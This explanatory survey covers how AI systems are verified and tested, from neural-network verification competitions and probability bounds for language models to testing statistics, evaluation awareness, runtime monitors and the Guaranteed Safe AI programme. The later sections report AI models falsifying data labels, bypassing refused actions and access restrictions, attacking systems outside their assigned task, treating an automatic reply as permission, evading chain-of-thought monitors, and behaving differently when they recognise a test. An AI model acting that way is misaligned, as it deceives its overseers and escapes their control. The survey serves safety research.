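Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports eleven teams and 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines splitting with bounds that depend on the input, and runs on graphics processors.

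The rate varies between benchmarks, and so does the region that a proof covers:

| Network | Inputs covered by one problem | Parameters | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | ranges of the aircraft's state | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | every state within fixed bounds | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | a box around the encoded rewordings of one sentence | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
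| VGG-16 image classifier | one photo with changes to between one pixel and all of them | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | one picture with small changes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | one picture with changes of up to 1/255 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how difficult it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 claims about the largest network but failed on more than a third of those about the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. A problem is easier if the region is small or if few neurons switch on or off within it.

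The overall figure of 94% also depends on the choice of problems. Almost a third of them concern the sentence classifiers, which have a single hidden layer. The winning team proposed at least seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, but for several of these it had removed pictures that a simple method could already verify.

The controller benchmark comes closest to a global claim. Each network combines a controller, a model of the system it controls and a certificate that marks some states as safe. The verifier must show, for all states within the bounds, that the marked states meet the safety constraints and that no transition leads from a marked state to an unmarked one. This checks whether the marked states form an inductive invariant. The check succeeded for six of the twelve networks and produced a counterexample for the other six. The systems have only two to six state variables.

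The sentence classifiers address the rewording problem from the previous section. Another network first turns each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates. The benchmark's designers then generate rewordings of a sentence and find the smallest box that contains all their points. A proof covers every point in the box. The winner found a proof for 418 boxes and a counterexample for 662. But a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, and a rewording that the designers did not generate may lie outside the box.

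Researchers summarise many local proofs as *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures for which the network provably classifies the picture and every input within distance ε of it correctly. One network in the competition correctly classified 83.5% of 10,000 test pictures. For ε = 2/255, its certified accuracy was 66.0%, and the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per picture on 6.6% of the pictures. A similar network trained for ε = 8/255 correctly classified 57.2% and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. These proofs cover only the regions around the test pictures.

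A verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Counterexamples are easy to check by running the network on them, but the tools did not have to submit their proofs, so a false claim of a proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, one of the tools, claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than the winner, and received full points, although it had given ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues aim to make proofs compulsory in the long term.

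Even a correct proof usually applies to a slightly idealised network. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so an input very close to a decision boundary may in practice get a different class from the one proved.

### Language models at one prompt

A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times larger than the largest network in the competition. It also assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so each prompt leads to a probability distribution over answers rather than a single output. A natural specification is a limit on the probability of a bad answer, like the 2% limit on the chance of deletion.

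*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed limits on this probability for one prompt. It needs the model's token probabilities and a program that checks whether a finished answer is acceptable. It explores the possible answers as a tree, starting with the most probable beginnings.

Suppose a prompt asks for a private email address. At first, the probability of a leak could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The tool finds that the model refuses with probability 60%, so the probability of a leak is at most 40%. It then finds that the model answers "Sure" followed by a real address with probability 25%. The probability of a leak must now be between 25% and 40%, whatever the remaining answers contain. These limits are valid at every stage, so the tool can stop at any time.

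Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of search needs fewer evaluations of the language model to resolve every beginning whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. But many rare answers can together have a high probability. With a tolerance of 0.1%, an average of 22% of the probability remained unresolved for one model.

They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and writing toxic text. They call a prompt risky if the probability of a bad answer is above 10%, and safe otherwise. On toxicity, the tool showed that 281 prompts were risky for Gemma-3-12B and one was safe, and it could not classify the other 18. For Qwen3-4B, the counts were 54, 142 and 104. A baseline that samples answers and adds up their exact probabilities could show only 52 of Gemma's prompts to be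 risky, partly because sampling the same answer twice adds no information. The tool took about two minutes per prompt.

Each of these results covers one exact prompt, so changing a single word requires a new check, whereas a local proof for an image classifier covers a whole region of inputs. A "safe" result still allows one bad answer in ten. The results also assume that the model samples tokens from its unmodified probabilities (temperature 1) and that answers stop after 16 or 32 tokens, depending on the task. Longer answers are the main obstacle because the number of possible beginnings grows quickly with length.

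The method can also treat part of the model's text as a fixed input. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may judge a model's safety by reading it. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten coding prompts from two such models. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

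### From one prompt to a distribution

Wadhwa and colleagues define a distribution of prompts so that they can draw conclusions about more than one prompt. For each task, they pair each of up to 50 requests with 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts meant to provoke a bad answer. They draw 300 of these combinations at random and check each with the tool, which gives an exact guarantee for that prompt. From the results, they calculate a confidence interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution.

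With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email distribution are risky for each of the five models. For insecure code, at least 27% of prompts are risky for each model, and at least 46% are for Llama-3.3-70B. For toxicity, the lower limit ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to about 90% for the worst model.

These percentages apply to prompts designed to cause trouble, so they don't estimate how often ordinary users get bad answers. They are also lower limits on risk, because unsettled prompts count as not risky. The figures can establish that a model is unsafe on many of these prompts, but not that it is safe on the rest.

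Other researchers have certified language models for bias, risks in longer conversations and an agent's choice of tools. According to Wadhwa and colleagues, those guarantees rely on sampling or randomly altered inputs, so they don't include exact limits for each prompt. They also describe a 2026 method by Nazeri and colleagues that proves a lower limit on the probability of harmful content. Without an upper limit, the method can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but not that it is safe.

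### Proofs about all inputs of a small transformer

Current methods cannot produce a proof that covers all of a language model's possible prompts, but researchers have proved results about all possible inputs for very small versions of the transformer, the type of network that language models use. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 single-layer transformers to find the largest of four integers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

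The goal was to prove a lower limit on accuracy over all these inputs, weighting each input equally. The simplest way to prove such a limit is to run the network on every input. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average, which leaves about 13,000 wrong answers. A typical network therefore satisfies "at least 99% of answers are right" but not "the answer is right at every input".

Running every input soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. Using ten numbers instead of four would give about 69 billion times as many inputs. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for shorter proofs, using *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's weights produce its behaviour. They found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and then copy what they attend to. The number 60, for example, gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 59.

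This makes it possible to infer the answer on one input from the answers on others. For example, if the network is right on (5, 60, 5, 30), (12, 60, 12, 30) and a few similar inputs, it must also be right on (5, 60, 12, 30). The proof therefore only has to examine inputs with at most three different numbers. The computation required grows with the cube of the range of numbers but only with the square of the input's length, so lengthening the input from four numbers to ten would increase it about sixfold.

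Still shorter proofs replace parts of the calculation with their worst possible values. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| worst-case values for some parts | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| the same, with cruder treatment of sums | 34.9% | about 2 million |

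The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its result is less than five percentage points lower. Most of that gap comes from inputs on which the proof is inconclusive, not from errors by the network. The last two rows differ for the same reason that the bound on the absolute value of x is loose. The cruder version finds the worst value of each term in a sum separately, although the terms depend on a common number and can't all be at their worst together.

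The limits also tended to be tighter for networks whose weights matched the simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to grade explanations of how a network works. A good explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight limit.

Larger networks raise a problem already present in these small ones. Every simplification leaves a small error, and a proof must assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices before multiplying them, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the accuracy they could prove became trivial. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. One of their suggestions is to estimate the typical error instead of the worst one, but the result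 would no longer be a proof.

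## What do tests of an AI system show about untested states?

No current verifier can prove what a large language model will do on every input, so developers and outside researchers run the model on chosen inputs and record what it does. Each test covers one run from one state. What that run shows about other runs and states depends on the claim being tested.

### One failure and many passes

A single test in which the six-state agent deletes the files disproves the claim "the agent never deletes files", but no number of passed tests proves it. A million passes from the idle state, for example, don't show whether the agent deletes files in the maintenance state.

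One success shows that a system *can* produce an outcome, but a hundred failed attempts don't show that it can't.

If a model chooses its words at random, passing a test once doesn't show that it will pass again, even on the same input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

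An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and the more answers it checked for each request, the more likely it was to flag a harmless one by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests sampled 10,000 times would have a flagged answer even if the model never gave a harmful one.

### The rule of three

Passes do limit how often a system fails, provided that the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as the uses. If the failure rate is p, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

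(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A system that fails 0.1% of the time would still pass all 3,000 tests about once in twenty attempts, and it would fail about 10,000 times in ten million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in ten million uses would take 30 million passes without a failure.

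The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests consist of 30 scenarios with 100 slight variations each, and all variations of a scenario pass or fail together. The engineer then has only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10%.

Such a bound may not hold when the prompt changes, as a result in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would cause, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. If those 20,000 runs were independent, they give an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification with the explanation. The rate without it was 0.17%, more than ten times as high. A tester who always included the explanation would have seen no falsification.

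Random tests can miss a failure that has a rare trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. If one prompt in a million contains the phrase, a test of 3,000 random prompts has a 0.3% chance of including it. If the phrase never occurs in the test distribution, the model could pass any number of tests and still fail on every prompt that contains it.

### Estimating rare failures from few samples

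Directly measuring a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of samples. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correct for the difference, a technique called *importance sampling*.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.01%, and the unsafe version gives it with probability 20%. Each occurrence in the unsafe version's samples then counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 instead of 1. In 500 samples, the unsafe version gives the answer about 100 times, so the estimate for the original model is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.01%. In 500 samples from the original model, the answer would probably never appear.

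Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by computing the average difference between the network's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then adding it to the activations while the model writes. They can also have the unsafe version write only the beginning of an answer and the original model write the rest, which keeps the answer closer to what the original would produce.

For most requests, estimates from 1,000 samples agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. But 10,000 direct samples can't measure a rate far below one in 10,000, so this comparison doesn't confirm the method for rarer failures. The estimate will also usually be too low if the original model gives some kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives. Even an exact probability for one request is a poor guide to similar requests, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings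 can change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to try to predict how likely the worst request in a large deployment is to get a bad answer. They measure the probability p of a bad answer for each test request. They assume that −ln p for the worst request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

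For example, suppose the probability p is 0.03% for the worst of 100 requests and 1.8% for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln p has halved, from about 8 to about 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, −ln p will be about 2 for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 1 for the worst of 100,000, so the forecast probabilities are about 14% and 37%. In practice, the forecast uses a trend fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

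Most of this team worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on its Claude models. When they used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests.

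In these experiments, the test requests and the deployment requests came from the same generator. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and they point out that real attackers may adapt their requests to the model. The method can therefore predict the effect of sending more requests of the same kind, but not the effect of a trigger that never appears in the test requests.

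### Testing against published specifications

Several developers publish documents that describe how their language models should behave. These documents are in ordinary language, so a test needs a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether an answer complies.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose that, at a minimum, a developer's model should satisfy the developer's specification when the developer's own model is the judge. They divided documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each. The share of compliant answers was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Google's document dates from 2022 and describes an earlier chatbot, Sparrow, so the 64% may be a poor measure of how well Google's newer models follow the rules they learned in training.

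Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would produce both good and bad answers, so these figures don't estimate compliance in everyday use. Some failures came from the wording of the specification. OpenAI's document said that in an emergency the model should give a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, search for such faults systematically. They generated over 300,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between two values. In one, a user about to address the board asks for a paragraph that promises guaranteed savings, without any caveats. Three language models then judged whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's specification:

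| Scenarios | All five comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI's models disagree strongly | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five very different answers all violate a specification, there may be no answer that satisfies it. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found principles that contradict each other. When no answer can satisfy the specification, a failed test is evidence against the specification rather than the model.

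But the result depends heavily on the judges, who agreed only about 70% of the time. Of the scenarios where the models disagreed most, all five models failed in 9.7% when a failure required a majority of judges, and in 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough.

Both papers tested models that newer ones have since replaced. OpenAI's system card for Astra, from September 2026, compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests of whether a model respects restrictions:

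| What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| retrying or bypassing an action that an automatic reviewer has refused | 5% | 0% |
| working around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| attacking a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| causing an unintended outcome in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI was testing its own product. It made the cases difficult on purpose and switched off the safeguards that users' requests normally pass through, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. It wrote the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have been trained on them. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

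### When being tested is part of the state

A language model responds to everything in its input, including signs of a test, such as an invented company or a task that seems deliberately impossible. If the office agent can recognise a test, its state "working" splits into "working in a test" and "working for a real person", and its policy can differ between the two. The tests cover only the first. The absence of any sign of a test could then trigger bad behaviour, and no recognisable test can contain that trigger.

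Researchers usually measure this *evaluation awareness* by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, also presents evidence that awareness reduces covert misbehaviour, so the researchers could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement they had measured after safety training.

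In Apollo's later tests of Astra, the chain of thought showed awareness in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but mentions in half of them that it may be in a test. If only the other 1,500 resemble real use, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The 0.2% bound assumes that the model writes down every suspicion. If it recognised all 3,000 tests but mentioned this in only half of them, the passes give no bound on its failure rate outside tests. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may be careless when it thinks it is in a toy environment.

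One reply is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that employees had given its coding agent, Codex. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had two language models, Astra and Sol, each write a new final turn, while another language model imitated the tools. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. When Sol was shown a real run alongside one of Astra's simulated runs and had to pick the real one, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

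Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the difference, but this check can't detect unspoken suspicions. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought. The tasks came from OpenAI's staff, so the rates may not hold for other users.

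Removing every clue is also hard. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment. AISI reports that, despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

A model's internal activations may also show that it suspects a test when its chain of thought doesn't mention this. Researchers can suppress the activations linked to recognising a test and see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found more misbehaviour in some cases. The method only works if the researchers have found the right activations. The altered network is also a different system from the one people use, and there is no known weight to correct for the difference, as there is in importance sampling.

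### A rate from one simulated setting

In September 2026, AISI published a test in which models had to solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models imitated the outside world, so no real system was at risk, and the classifiers that normally block such activity were off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

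These rates depend on details of the setting. OpenAI's system card reports that in AISI's tests, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra also often asked for permission, which a real person might have refused. Instead it got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval.

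The two remaining cases refute the claim that explicit instructions always keep Astra within scope in this simulation. Whether the claim also fails for real systems depends on why Astra acted as it did. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacks only what it correctly believes to be simulated, the test is much weaker evidence about how it would act on real networks. However, in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

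An earlier AISI evaluation unintentionally gave some evidence from outside a simulation. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. So such behaviour also occurs on real systems, but these runs don't show how often it happens with Astra or in ordinary tasks.

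The starting state can matter as much as the instructions. In a later AISI test, Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 11 completed runs, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a configuration error had given both models more access at the start than the testers intended. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the results give 95% lower bounds of 76% and 78% on the success rates from that starting state. They give no bound for an attacker who starts outside the network, and AISI plans to test both starting positions. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warns that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

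### Monitoring the current run

A *runtime monitor* is a program that evaluates a run while it happens. Like a reward monitor, it reads the run one step at a time, but it outputs verdicts instead of rewards.

A safety violation occurs within a finite part of a run, so a monitor with access to the relevant facts can detect it. The monitor can confirm that a liveness property such as "eventually done" has been satisfied, but it can never report a violation. It can never report either result for "the agent returns to idle again and again forever", and most liveness requirements on systems that run indefinitely have this form. Engineers can instead set a deadline, such as "the agent returns to idle within an hour", which turns the requirement into a safety property that the monitor can check.

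Detection may also come too late. A monitor that detects only the "deleted" state reports the problem after the files are gone. To prevent the loss, it must stop the agent in the "maintenance" state, or preferably before the agent enters it, which requires the engineer to know in advance that maintenance leads to deletion. The automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent works preventively. It is a second model that examines certain commands before they run and can block them.

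Many violations by language-model agents have no exact definition, so the monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI uses these monitors wherever Astra works with tools. Inside the company, the system alerts people who can stop the work. But OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when researchers instruct it to.

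A monitor that misses some violations also weakens the bound from the rule of three. If the monitor catches a share d of violations, n runs without an alarm give an upper bound of 3/(d × n) on the failure rate. With d = 50%, 3,000 such runs give a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The engineer has to estimate d from known violations, and the monitor may catch a smaller share of the kinds nobody has seen yet.

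Monitoring has a clear advantage over testing because it observes real uses. The rule of three then applies to the actual distribution of tasks, and the number of runs can be very large. But monitoring provides no information about runs that did not occur. If nobody has tried to stop the office agent, its record doesn't show whether anyone could have. If people start giving it new kinds of work, the bound from its earlier runs no longer applies.

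## What counts as every possible state in the real world?

In a proof, "every state" means every state in the structure used to describe the real system. The proof can cover states that no test has visited, but only if someone included them in that structure. A global claim can therefore be true of the structure and false of the real system.

Formal verification relates a system, a description of its environment and a specification. The structure of the six-state agent merges the system with its environment. The agent's program determines which command it issues next, but the environment determines whether the person approves and whether a command to save a file succeeds.

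Suppose an engineer removes the states "maintenance" and "deleted" from the agent, along with the code behind them. "Not deleted" is then true at all four remaining states, so it holds even under the global reading. But the files are on a server that erases old files whenever its disk is full, and the structure doesn't mention the disk. The state "working" therefore covers both working with free space and working with a full disk, and in the second case the files can disappear. The proof is valid, but only for a server that never erases anything. A global proof covers every state in the structure, including unreachable ones, but not states that nobody described.

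### Describing the environment

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) names environment modelling as the first of five challenges in proving AI systems correct. In earlier successes of formal verification, such as verifying device drivers, engineers knew exactly which signals could pass between the system and its environment, but not which ones would, so they allowed for any sequence that met certain constraints.

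A description of the environment is *over-approximate* if it includes everything the environment can do and possibly some things it can't. A safety proof based on such a description also holds for the real system, because the description includes every real run.

This reasoning fails for requirements like "EF done", which require an option to exist. Suppose the engineer doesn't know whether the agent's stop button is connected and includes both possibilities. "The person can still stop the agent" is then true in the description, because the button works on some run, even though the real button may be disconnected. For this kind of requirement, the engineer must include only transitions that are certain to be available. For "Wherever the agent gets to, the person can still stop it", the engineer must include every move the agent might make but only the stops that are certain to work.

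Proving that an AI system is safe requires a description of its environment, which can be hard to write. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible to list all the variables that matter. If the description lets other drivers do anything, the verifier will report so many unrealistic crashes that its results are useless. Engineers can instead learn a model of human drivers from data, but its accuracy depends on the data and the features they choose.

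Seshia and colleagues propose searching for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the specification, then monitoring them while the system runs. For the office agent, one assumption could be that the server's disk always has free space. The proof then shows that the files survive as long as the assumption holds. Ideally, the assumptions would be as weak as possible, but they must also be quick to check and easy for people to understand. By 2016, Seshia and colleagues had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases. The proof that the assumptions suffice also depends on a list of variables, so if the engineer never considered that a second program might delete the files, the monitor won't check for one.

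### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to make such proofs the basis of safety for advanced AI. Their position paper, whose authors include Seshia, describes a family of designs with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
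- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The AI can't act directly, because the verifier must first approve its outputs.

In the formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI observes. It returns a set because the designers may not know the exact probabilities. For example, the one-task agent with the bug had a 1.98% chance of deleting the files when the person approved half of the results. If the engineer knows only that the person approves between 30% and 70% of them, that chance is between 1.4% and 3.3%. A guarantee has to cover the worst case, so the engineer can no longer promise a risk of at most 2%.

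The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. The definition doesn't include a start state, so the specification's author has to choose whether the number measures the risk from one state, the average risk over a start distribution, or the worst risk at any state. Even the worst risk at any state covers only the states in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification, but the verifier can't check this because it has access only to the world model.

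"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, the assumptions are implicit in the training data. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4, someone has proved that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. At level 5 there is no world model, and the specification must hold in every possible world.

Only level 5 takes "every possible state" literally, and few claims can be proved at that level. In some possible world, printing "hello" causes the server to delete the files, so no claim about the effects of an output can hold in all worlds. A claim about the outputs themselves, such as "the program never issues a delete command", can still hold. Level 4 is also limited, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells as well as on physics, and researchers have to infer that state from data.

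Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, this is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, not from the proof. Partly for this reason, they suggest verifying the AI for short periods, monitoring whether the world model still fits the observations, and keeping a backup system ready.

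### The British research programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into this approach, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple launched the programme and is now its technical adviser. ARIA described the original aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA also planned to give a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning.

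The programme has since changed course. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, its revised thesis of May 2026, that it did so because AI advanced faster than expected and international agreement to use gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million to tools that let AI agents write and check proofs. It also dropped a planned funding round for applications involving physical processes. Existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to completion. The new applications start with cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

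The environment is easier to describe in cybersecurity, because a program's immediate environment consists of its inputs and the machine it runs on. Engineers understand these much better than city traffic or the human body. There is also a precedent from an earlier American programme, in which, according to Ammann, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the current programme no longer plans to show that a gatekeeper can control a powerful AI in the physical world, so it won't settle whether the 2024 proposal works there.

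### Objections and replies

Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She responds mainly to Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and to a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal verification. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the verifier in this approach checks something simpler than a large model's weights, such as a plan the AI proposes for a power grid. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest making the system easier to verify by replacing neural networks with ordinary software that AI writes and a verifier proves correct. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes such software but doubts that it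 can compete with machine learning on the tasks where machine learning is strongest, so the risks of those tasks would remain.

He also objects that with a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Dickson similarly says that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. The proponents accept that their guarantees are relative to a model, but reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

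They also say that the model doesn't have to be exact. A model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting its exact value. In the dispute over DNA synthesis, Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the whole human body from detailed data about its initial condition. Ammann replies that it is enough to check whether any protein of the virus could help it enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus can't infect people. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but an over-approximate description is allowed to be too strict.

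This answers the demand for a whole-body simulation, but it covers only one kind of harm. A DNA sequence for a toxin, or for a virus that destroys crops, could pass the check. The check also needs a complete list of the proteins on human cells and a reliable way to predict how they interact with the virus's proteins. Ammann acknowledges that the larger defence she would build on it is beyond current capabilities.

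Another reply is to limit the claim to domains that scientists understand well. Ammann names electrical grids and supply chains as suitable, but says the approach isn't promising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of current and near-future AI to argue that it is needed. The complaint is fair, because many of the dangers in the 2024 paper come from AI systems in open-ended settings. Ammann argues more narrowly that secure infrastructure would limit the damage any dangerous AI could do, and that this makes the research worth funding even if it may fail.

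Hatfield-Dodds adds that monitoring a system at runtime would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but if the proof shows only that the files survive as long as the disk has free space, someone has to monitor the free space.

Ammann also describes a design that avoids long-term predictions by pairing an advanced AI with a simple backup controller. For the office agent, a state is recoverable if the backup can return the agent to idle with the files intact. Idle, working, asking and done are recoverable, but maintenance is not. Before each action, a checker confirms that the agent will stay in a recoverable state. If the checker can't confirm this, the backup takes over. This makes recoverability an inductive invariant, whatever the advanced AI proposes. The engineer must still prove that the backup works from every recoverable state, and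 this proof depends on the world model.

Dickson's last objection is that a correct proof may describe a different machine from the one actually in use. Ammann suggests addressing this with cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering, but her 2026 thesis still lists the problem as an open challenge.

### Which objections also apply to a single state

The objection about size mainly affects global claims. The tool BEAVER can bound the risk of a bad answer to one prompt even for a large language model, but no current tool can do this for all prompts.

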